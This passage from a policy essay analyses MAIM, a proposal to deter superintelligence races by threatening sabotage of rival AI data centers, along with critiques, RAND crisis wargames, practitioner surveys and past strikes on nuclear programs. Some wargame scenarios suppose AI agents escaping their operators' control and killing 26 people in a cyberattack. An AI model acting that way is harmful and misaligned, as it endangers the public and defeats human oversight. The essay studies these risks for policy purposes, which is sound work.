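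To keep this standoff stable, MAIM's proponents borrow from the Cold War. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each would stay vulnerable and neither would be tempted to strike first. MAIM would need a similar understanding that nobody fortifies AI data centers. Its proponents also want each side to build data centers far from cities and to explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that the other does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. Inspectors, perhaps AI systems that report only whether a facility is creating a dangerous new model, would allow rivals to spare the data centers that run consumer services. The standoff is supposed to last some years, until states can verify each other's conduct well enough to proceed safely.

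A threat works only on a government that weighs consequences, so the proposal pairs deterrence with nonproliferation measures for everyone else. Sellers of advanced chips would need licenses, officials would track the chips, and the chips could report their location. Developers would protect their model weights from theft. These measures are aimed mainly at terrorists and pariah states, unlike American controls meant to slow China, but Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the view that American firms should sell chips to any buyer who can pay, including adversaries.

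The two halves of the proposal are in tension, because MAIM depends on great powers being able to see into each other's labs, which makes it harder to secure those labs against thieves, as nonproliferation requires. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might want labs to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor them and cyberattacks keep working. A lab that Chinese intelligence can enter is probably also easier for a criminal gang to enter.

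Hendrycks and colleagues chose threats partly because they distrust the alternatives. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. They also expect that a secret American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible from space and would provoke the attack it was meant to avoid. They do not reject treaties, but they think states would break one that was not backed by a threat of force.

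### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state can sabotage the right project at the right time only if it knows what its rival is building. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side will know enough. Chips and data centers are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than the leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

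Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that leave analysts little time. At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, so a foreign intelligence service has a great deal to watch. An agent who can judge how close a lab is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, so the lab's government cannot easily tell monitoring from an attempt to win the race.

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, Washington sees Beijing stockpile chips for a national cloud service and begins sabotage. This resembles the mistaken attack in Debs and Monteiro's model. Arnold worries equally about a miss, such as a new model architecture that nobody in Washington notices until too late. A government that believes a miss would be fatal will tolerate many false alarms. If each government knows that the other reasons this way, each has a motive to strike first. *Seeking stability in the competition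 for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept most of this but deny that it counts against their proposal. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would reduce the danger by adding inspections, agreed escalation ladders and regular talks. They also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond.

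This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM invents the danger, but it doesn't show that threatening sabotage reduces the danger. Inspections and talks would help with or without the threat, and the threat gives governments a standing reason to act on bad information. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will not hurry to open their data centers without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage gives them one. The disagreement is therefore over whether Washington and Beijing would accept inspection without the threat. The threat could also make them less willing to accept it, since a government that expects sabotage has a good reason to keep foreigners out.

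### What would trigger an attack

Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than AI development does, because everyone agrees on what a nuclear strike is. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state gradually adds computing power and enlarges its training runs, and no single step seems worth a war. They also say that the world regards training a model as normal business and bombing a data center as outrageous. That attitude would have to change for MAIM to work.

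Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They think disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state is designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet the uncertainty still restrains Russia.

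These comparisons are weaker than they look, because both sides can see a blackout or an intruding aircraft, even if they disagree about how serious it is. A recursion would take place on a company's computers and would probably arrive by degrees, as AI systems took over more of the research. Delaney himself calls this threshold fuzzy and continuous. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also warns that a recursion might run its course in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections are longer, and that if those projections are wrong, inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety.

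They concede that a state would do little to shape its rival's expectations by threatening sabotage if the rival reached "AGI", because the term is too vague. This concession matters for later proposals.

If talks fail to establish where the line is, Hendrycks and Khoja's last resort is to use a first, mild act of sabotage to signal to the rival that it has crossed one. This works only if the rival recognizes the sabotage and knows who did it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer who expects mysterious failures is deterred regardless of who causes them. Both claims can be true, but not of the same operation, since a secret attack can delay a program but sending a message takes an acknowledged one.

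### Hardening, hiding and rebuilding

Routine threats of sabotage would give states an obvious reason to make their AI programs harder to damage. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to move training between sites, spread it across many of them, conceal some, put others underground and rebuild what it loses. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that defending a program would take money and time away from research. They argue that a rival that diverts these resources has already slowed down and has also revealed its intentions, since a government that refuses inspections and fortifies its program despite repeated warnings is probably planning a breakout.

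The first half of that reply is convincing for the near term. The second half depends on the assumption that governments harden data centers only to win the AI race. In 2026 armed forces attacked data centers in the Gulf and in Russia during wars fought for other reasons, so any prudent operator now has reason to add air defenses, backup sites and spare capacity. A Chinese analyst could not tell whether an American facility was fortified against Beijing's reaction to superintelligence or against Iranian drones.

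Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. With a lead that short, a six-month delay from successful sabotage would matter a good deal, but it would change who is ahead without ending the race. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years, which would cause a longer delay than destroying any one building.

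Rehman and colleagues make a more basic objection: a state loses about the same whether it stops its program or saboteurs stop it, so it may as well try. If winning is worth V to the racing state, stopping is worth nothing, and the state loses L when its attempt is sabotaged, it will race whenever (1 − q)V is greater than qL, where q is the probability that sabotage succeeds. With invented values of 100 for V and 20 for L, the money already spent, sabotage must succeed more than 83 percent of the time to deter the state. If the saboteur also threatens things outside the AI program and raises L to 100, a success rate just above 50 percent is enough.

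Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of cyberattacks will be enough to deter a rival, but the more severe options on their escalation ladder matter more than they suggest. If a rival stands to lose only its AI program, the threat will deter it only if the sabotage is nearly certain to work, and training runs are too complicated for anyone to be certain of that in advance. Harsher punishments would deter a rival even at lower odds of success, but they are also the most likely to start a war.

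Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be worthwhile even if it does not stop a determined racer. It can discourage the riskiest methods, above all a recursion, push the rival toward safer ones, and force it to spend on protection. This claim is more modest than the original one, that a state seeking a monopoly must expect rivals to disable its project before completion.

### Threatening a nuclear power

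Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that the victim could deter the sabotage. America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be far more dangerous than a cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation against the danger the project posed, and might reasonably conclude that possible domination later was better than possible nuclear war now.

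Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this objection directly. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, so sabotaging it is self-defense, and that international norms will come to accept this as officials grasp the stakes. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

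MAIM's proponents cite the threat of nuclear retaliation for devastating cyberattacks as proof that deterrence works without a clear line. But if that threat protects the American power grid, it should also protect American data centers and the power plants that feed them, which would make sabotage under MAIM harder to carry out.

The mildest forms of sabotage avoid most of these objections. States already spy on each other constantly, and Delaney notes that cyberattacks, unlike missile strikes, are normal practice. A quiet operation that set a rival's training back a few weeks would probably not provoke a nuclear response, but it would probably not stop a superpower from building superintelligence either.

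Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months. If they did, he gives another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 percent.

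| Outcome implied by Delaney's figures | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it, but no attack causes a six-month delay | 28% |
| Attacks cause such a delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |
| Attacks cause such a delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The last row is alarming because the numbers imply a two-in-five chance that the victim fights on after sabotage that does serious damage. The numbers are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney acknowledges that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. His definition also leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which the threat works so well that nobody has to carry it out. That outcome would fall in the second row because there would be no attacks.

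### Whether survival is really at stake

The case for accepting such risks depends on whether superintelligence could destroy a nuclear-armed state's independence. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that anyone could be confident of disarming such a state, even with AGI. Delaney adds that even an imaginative attack, such as tiny drones that block missile launches, would probably miss something. If dozens of warheads survived, the attacker's cities would still be in danger.

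Fearon's argument weakens MAIM in two ways. A state that expects its nuclear weapons to survive a rival's superintelligence has less reason to attack the rival's data centers. And even if superintelligence would eventually defeat nuclear deterrence, a state would have to carry out the sabotage before then, while the rival's nuclear deterrent is still fully in force.

Conventional war may also be harder to transform than enthusiasts expect. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, argues that militaries adapt to each other under pressure, so even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily against a great power. If policymakers share that view, the essay concludes, wars to prevent AGI should be unlikely. That condition matters because, on Mueller's view, mistaken leaders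 could start a war over a superweapon that would never have existed.

Analysts disagree about whether Chinese leaders accept the argument about superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national security analysts understand it and that Chinese analysts should be presumed just as alert. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official Chinese perceptions describe experts who see AI competition as gradual and care as much about spreading the technology through the economy as about having the best model. Delaney adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. This skepticism makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but it also means that Chinese threats would not be restraining American labs, since Beijing would see no reason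 to make them.

Burdette and Demelash examine which beliefs would make leaders more likely to attack a rival's AI program. Their study, which also circulates as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, assumes that rapid progress continues and asks how leaders would respond politically. According to the newsletter Import AI, the odds of attack are highest if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. Each of these beliefs gives leaders more reason to act early. They would have time to catch up if the shift were large but slow, and may be able to tolerate one that is fast but temporary.

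Burdette and Demelash then analyzed three scenarios in which such pressure might lead to war. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but found preventive war relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a state that fears a rival's future AGI must act on a forecast, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, can see that its rival has not caught up, and may believe that AGI protects it from retaliation.

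If they are right, MAIM mostly addresses the less likely of the two wars. Its threats are meant to stop any state from gaining a monopoly. Once a state had one, it might want to remove the laggard's ability to sabotage.

The finding also creates a problem for people who try to warn governments. If belief in powerful AI makes attack more likely, every persuasive briefing about superintelligence could slightly raise the risk of war. Import AI asks whether it would be better to keep policymakers uninformed and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives, and considers the case against doing so less obvious than it seems. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to act early especially strong, or could discourage leaders from gambling on a danger whose size and timing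 they cannot judge.

### Stokes's advice and the reaction to it

In August 2026 the debate moved from deterrence theory toward contingency planning when Stokes, in his report for CNAS, proposed an exercise on intervening against China. At an online event a few days later, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. The intervention could begin with infiltration or cyberattacks, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Kinetic attacks would be the most dangerous option and "the final option," according to his report, as quoted by TechRadar.

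The steps resemble the MAIM ladder, but their purpose differs. Hendrycks and colleagues want mutual vulnerability to restrain every state that bids for dominance, including the United States. CNAS recommends that Washington keep American technology from helping China's AI program and open diplomatic channels about AGI, but it does not ask the United States to hold back in return. Delaney expects that a state would provoke escalation if it sabotaged its rival while racing ahead, and would have a better chance of a settlement if it accepted limits on its own program.

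Stokes's trigger is also AGI, a threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja consider too vague to deter anyone. That vagueness might make a rehearsal useful. If officials in an exercise cannot agree on what evidence would show that China was close to AGI, they will have discovered an important problem before a real crisis.

American critics immediately raised the nuclear risk. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it the height of recklessness to strike Chinese data centers because of how someone might use them in future. A TechRadar writer asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would then be entitled to bomb American data centers for the same reason. Under MAIM it would be, because the same logic applies to whichever state is ahead.

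The Chinese press reacted furiously. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Communist Party tabloid Global Times, described talk of force against civilian infrastructure as indistinguishable from terrorism. It presented the report as proof that American technology policy had moved from a contest over rules to fantasies of force, and warned that such ideas could pass through Washington's revolving door into official policy. It also called for open international cooperation on AI. A tabloid commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis, and this one was responding to missiles rather than quiet sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that norms will shift until states accept disrupting dangerous AI projects as self-defense, but in September 2026 Beijing's public language showed little sign of that shift.

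### Averting attack without threatening it

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI program considers how much it fears the program, how much damage an attack would do, and how much harm it would suffer in return. The alternatives to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) try to change these judgments without threatening anyone's research.

Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with the United States and China formally promising not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would write the promise into its doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others. It would also gather as much intelligence as possible on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society harder to damage. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. In his account,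 peace held because neither side could get away with a first strike, so the goal should be an AI industry that can survive an attack and a state that can still retaliate.

The plan depends on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one state could dominate. If he is wrong, promises will be of little use, because the commitment problem is worst when power shifts quickly. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

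Mazarr's plan also conflicts with itself, because he wants to learn as much as possible about China's programs while hiding and dispersing parts of America's own. If China follows the same advice, each side will see less of the other. Resilience makes an attack less useful, but concealment makes the rival worry more about what it cannot see. Air defenses and spare capacity would protect a program without this drawback, since a rival can count them and still inspect the chips.

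Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever state gets there first and however fast, rather than to influence the race itself. The United States would make its AI industry resilient. It would also develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, so that the adversary would gain little from aggression. Frelinger and Mueller argue that an all-out race is so dangerous because states believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country confident that it could cope with coming second would have much less reason to start a war to avoid it.

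Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States commits to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardens those projects and keeps rivals uncertain about their progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The United States could still win the race under this approach, but that is the outcome a frightened rival would most want to prevent.

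Supporters of these plans still have to answer the half of the MAIM argument that concerns accidents. Resilience can protect a country from a rival's missiles and cyberattacks, but it may do little against an AI that the rival has built and can no longer control. Neither retaliation nor a promise of restraint would deter such an AI. Mazarr includes AI alignment and control in his idea of resilience, but a country can apply them only to its own models. People who doubt that loss of control is the main danger can accept the rideout strategy as it stands, but anyone who thinks it is will want something that slows both programs, such as MIRI's draft treaty to halt the race to superintelligence.

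## What crisis exercises and surveys show

People who mainly fear a rival's victory want different policies from people who mainly fear losing control of the technology. The same split appeared among officials and analysts in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which simulate AI crises. Typically, ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator draws out their recommendations. A second briefing then describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year and said the goal was to prepare people for such crises, not to predict them. RAND's Center for the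 Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total number of sessions in the hundreds.

Games can also show whether a threat worked, which is hard to learn from history. Booth and Reddie (2026) point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that a successful threat leaves no evidence. If a state does nothing after a rival threatens it, an outsider cannot tell whether the threat worked or the state never planned to act. MAIM would always have this problem, since its supporters could not prove that fear of sabotage had kept the peace. In a game, a researcher can watch a player prepare an attack, receive a threat and back down.

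RAND's exercises are looser than that. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts search the notes for the judgments behind the recommendations, so the results are mostly players' arguments rather than vote counts. The mix of players also varies widely. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 players over four sessions, 17 of them current or former US officials and 33 analysts. One session consisted entirely of officials, while in another nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

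### Believing in a first-mover advantage

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. The $200 billion already looks small, since it is less than a third of what Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

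Predd and colleagues found that players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

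Everyone in a session heard the same briefing, so these differences came largely from what players already believed. The result fits Frelinger and Mueller's warning that belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is what makes the race so dangerous. But it does not show that the belief produced the aggressive advice, because players who already wanted to confront China may have been drawn to the first-mover argument.

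*Algorithmic Stability*, an older study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points the other way. In its randomized crisis games from early 2023, the level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. Those games treated AI as one part of military power, whereas Two Moonshots is entirely about AGI. Players who have only AGI to think about may give their beliefs about it more weight than a president would, since a president also has to consider allies, markets and an election.

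The players' wish to short-circuit procedure is worrying, because the usual procedures give someone a chance to question the intelligence. The players did see that they had to judge two technical claims, Beijing's 12-month timetable and the company's announcement. The company in the scenario has an obvious interest in exaggerating, since it is asking for help. Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and what that advantage would be.

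Much of the players' advice aimed to speed up their own side's AI development rather than slow a rival's. They often favored more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Officials who believe they are in a race naturally try to move faster, which leads the other side's officials to believe they are in one too.

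### The closing window

Cyber Surprise, an exercise RAND reported on in March 2026, brought players closer to an attack. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the results, describes the scenario. American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that analyzes code and repairs its weaknesses. As those weaknesses are fixed, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive.

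RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played this scenario six times in 2025. Many argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting the remaining access before it disappeared. Others suggested using intelligence operations to acquire the model, an option that CNAS also wants Washington to prepare. Several players described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it."

The Chinese action that prompted this reasoning was largely defensive, because China had begun by repairing its own software. To the players, it looked like the loss of an American advantage that might never come back, and in that situation Fearon's declining state prefers to fight early. The scenario also exposes a problem for MAIM, because an AI system that patches networks well would block the cyberattacks its supporters mainly rely on. A government that expected this would have a reason to sabotage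 its rival early, while it could still do so quietly.

The players recommended these steps without reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do and without knowing how far comparable American models had progressed, so they could not tell whether they were behind, or by how much. The second gap in their knowledge is much easier to close than the first, since the American government can ask American companies about their models.

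They also did not know whether the Chinese state was behind the attacks. A third party might have been exploiting the confusion, or the AI might have escaped its operators' control. RAND therefore included Cyber Surprise among the five scenarios in a later report, drawing on 26 games, about losing control of AI. If Beijing had lost control of its own system, both governments might want it sabotaged, and Washington would do better to offer help than to attack in secret.

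### Damage without a culprit

The exercise Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't learn until the second turn, a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out.

In all four sessions, players first argued about who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war that called for an assertive response, including moves to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with Beijing immediately to lock down networks. Players saw that the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. In RAND's scenario, wrongly blaming China in the first week would have alienated Beijing, whose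 cooperation mattered most in the second week.

When players faced a mysterious attack, uncertainty about whether more were coming inclined them toward aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures rather than caution. This fits poorly with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a developer who expects mysterious failures will be deterred regardless of who causes them. The comparison is imperfect, since 26 deaths would anger a government far more than a failed training run. But a state that secretly sabotages its rival's AI program over many months also leaves that rival wondering what comes next.

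Players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They wanted stronger cyberdefenses around critical infrastructure and military communications, a way to isolate data centers that an attacker might have compromised, and plans for neutralizing dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps are close to the resilience that Mazarr recommends, but the players arrived at them for the more practical reason that they did not know whom to retaliate against.

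In another set of games, the United States suffers the kind of attack that some Americans now discuss making on China. RAND ran the Societal Warfare scenario seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. China stirs up American anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and violence apart, and to work out who was responsible in time to respond. They also found that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. RAND recommends developing asymmetric responses and clear escalation strategies in advance. Without them, an American president could have to choose between a protest note and something drastic, which would make attacks harder to deter.

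### Nobody plays Beijing

The players in these scenarios take the American side, and RAND writes both turns in advance. A player who recommends sabotaging a Chinese model therefore never faces China's response. Retaliation is the greatest danger in attacking a nuclear power, but the players consider it only if one of them raises it.

The format also affects the results. Players discuss options that their fictional staffs present, so an option nobody recommended may not have been offered. The deadlines are also short, a year in Two Moonshots and about a week in Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. If players rarely proposed export controls or a treaty, it was probably because neither could have worked before the deadline. A longer scenario, beginning when both countries are still years from AGI, would be a fairer test of whether officials prefer force.

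League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an article for the defense site War on the Rocks, raise a broader objection to wargames. They argue that the games give players a strong and unrealistic bias toward action. A real president can wait for better intelligence, but people who have set aside an afternoon to manage a crisis probably want to act. League and Dawson also argue that players' backgrounds introduce biases that are hard to measure, and that other sciences would not accept so few runs with so many uncontrolled variables.

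RAND has begun to examine preventive attack more directly with a game called Breakwater. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) starts from the possibility that either side might attack parts of the other's AI industry to secure its own lead or keep the other from reaching AGI first. The means could include military force, cyberwarfare and anything else beyond normal peacetime statecraft. RAND designed the game to study when competitors would resort to such attacks, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they accept, and what stabilizes or destabilizes the rivalry over time.

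These questions go further than asking an American committee how it would respond to a briefing. RAND presents the results of its early games as initial observations and hypotheses. A handful of games can suggest which conditions make an attack tempting, but they cannot show how often real governments would attack under those conditions.

A crisis game in which Americans play the Chinese side can miss misunderstandings between the two countries. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organize, with an American team and a Chinese one. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Two American teams might well have missed this, because they would have shared an idea of what restraint looks like. MAIM's escalation ladder and Stokes's idea of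 beginning with cyberattacks both assume that a rival can recognize a limited attack as limited.

Most of the players in the exercises about China have been American, so the results are better evidence about debates in Washington than about debates in Beijing. Allied governments have begun to take part in similar exercises, though on other subjects. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. A European cabinet's interests in an American attack on China's data centers would differ from Washington's, since Europe could suffer the economic damage without having had any say in the decision.

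### What practitioners say in calmer conditions

Surveys collect people's views without the pressure of a simulated crisis. For the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, a group meant to include policymakers, military planners and technical experts. Most estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe to be at or above the level they would personally accept. Respondents would not make general-purpose, highly autonomous systems a priority, and they leaned toward caution in balancing speed against safety.

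These answers are striking because the respondents' profession trains them to worry about falling behind. The survey still calls for some caution, partly because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, supported it and was a partner in the project. The report's foreword also wrongly presents the size of the sample as a safeguard against bias in either direction. A bigger sample reduces random error, but it does not help if people who already worry about AI were more likely to answer.

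A preference for caution also does not settle how to treat a rival. Someone who thinks the risk is already too high could want a treaty that slows both countries, want the United States to go carefully while denying China chips, or conclude that a reckless Chinese program has to be stopped by force. In Two Moonshots, the players most concerned about safety were willing to trade some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing, which suggests that caution more naturally leads to support for a treaty. A practitioner could still hold each of the three views at a different stage of a race.

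Respondents broadly agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems, and they named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats. They disagreed about what form a loss of control would take and whether anyone would notice it before it mattered. This disagreement is a problem for any policy that depends on red lines, because American specialists who cannot agree on what losing control of an American model would look like will have a hard time recognizing it in a Chinese one.

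A country that prefers caution will find it difficult to act on that preference alone. Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games on economic disruption with players from the United States, Europe and Asia. The players found no easy way to choose between adopting AI faster to keep up with China, which threatened to worsen unrest at home, and slowing down, which risked losing economic and geopolitical ground. An agreement that slowed both countries would reduce the risk of losing ground if each believed the other was complying.

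Elected leaders would also have to consider voters, and practitioners are a poor guide to what voters will accept. Someone who has spent a career around intelligence agencies may regard sabotage as routine, while the public may see it as an act of war. The public would also get involved at a different stage for each policy. A president can order a covert operation without consulting anyone outside a small circle, and would face public anger only if the operation leaked or the victim retaliated. Chip controls reduce American companies' sales, which gives those companies a reason to lobby. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so its supporters would have to persuade the public before the limits took effect.

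## What happened after strikes on nuclear programs

Attacks on nuclear programs are the closest precedent for using force against a frontier AI program, because the attacking governments had to face a response, whereas RAND's players never had to face Beijing's. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. By his account, which predates the U.S. and Israeli bombing of Iran's program in 2025 and 2026, the targeted programs belonged to only four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Any pattern in the record therefore rests on the behavior of a few governments.

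### Which programs states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of when states attack, or consider attacking, nuclear programs. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected all the cases they knew of between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that such cases were more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the state with the program had a highly autocratic government, or if the two states had sharply different foreign policy interests.

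Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is very uncertain, as one would expect from so few cases. Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 when they reran the calculation with the original data and code, according to the entry *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Their result rules out an arithmetic error but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps picked and coded the right cases.

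They also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation kept states from attacking. That finding may not apply to AI rivals with nuclear weapons, because the targets in their data had none. In Fuhrmann's case histories, fear of the consequences did matter. Indira Gandhi approved plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and India dropped them at the last minute, partly because officials expected the world to condemn the attack. American officials considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex in 1994 but held back, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. Fear of the consequences may seldom stop leaders from planning a strike but often stop them from ordering it, which would reconcile these findings.

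Scholars disagree about when attacks come. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer observes that states have struck enemies they suspected of developing a nuclear option, rather than enemies on the verge of a bomb. Bas and Coe compared their model with the historical cases and found that attackers wait until a bomb seems imminent. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their results, a program's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explain most of the historical record. Bas and Coe also found that delaying a program or monitoring it better may encourage a state to seek the bomb. One plausible reason is that a rival that trusts its monitoring is more willing to leave an early program alone.

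The attack on Iran in June 2025 fits Bas and Coe's theory better, because American intelligence then thought Iran could build a bomb within months. If AI follows the same pattern, the risk of attack would stay low for years and then rise sharply when an intelligence agency reported that a rival was close to AGI.

### How much time the attacks bought

In a companion study, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's progress toward a bomb. The peacetime attacks did, though only modestly. Attacks during wars were less effective because bombers missed or planners did not know where the important sites were.

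Wartime attackers sometimes struggled even with a single target. Germany's reactor designs required heavy water, which came from one plant in occupied Norway. A British commando raid on the plant failed in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it and set production back by a few months. When the Germans then tried to ship the heavy water out, saboteurs sank the ferry. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites heavily, but many bombs missed, and some facilities survived because the United States did not know they existed.

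Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded that the attacks that delayed nuclear programs came well before the target was close to a bomb, when the attacker's legal case is weakest. A government that waits for better evidence will have a stronger justification, but the program will be harder to set back.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

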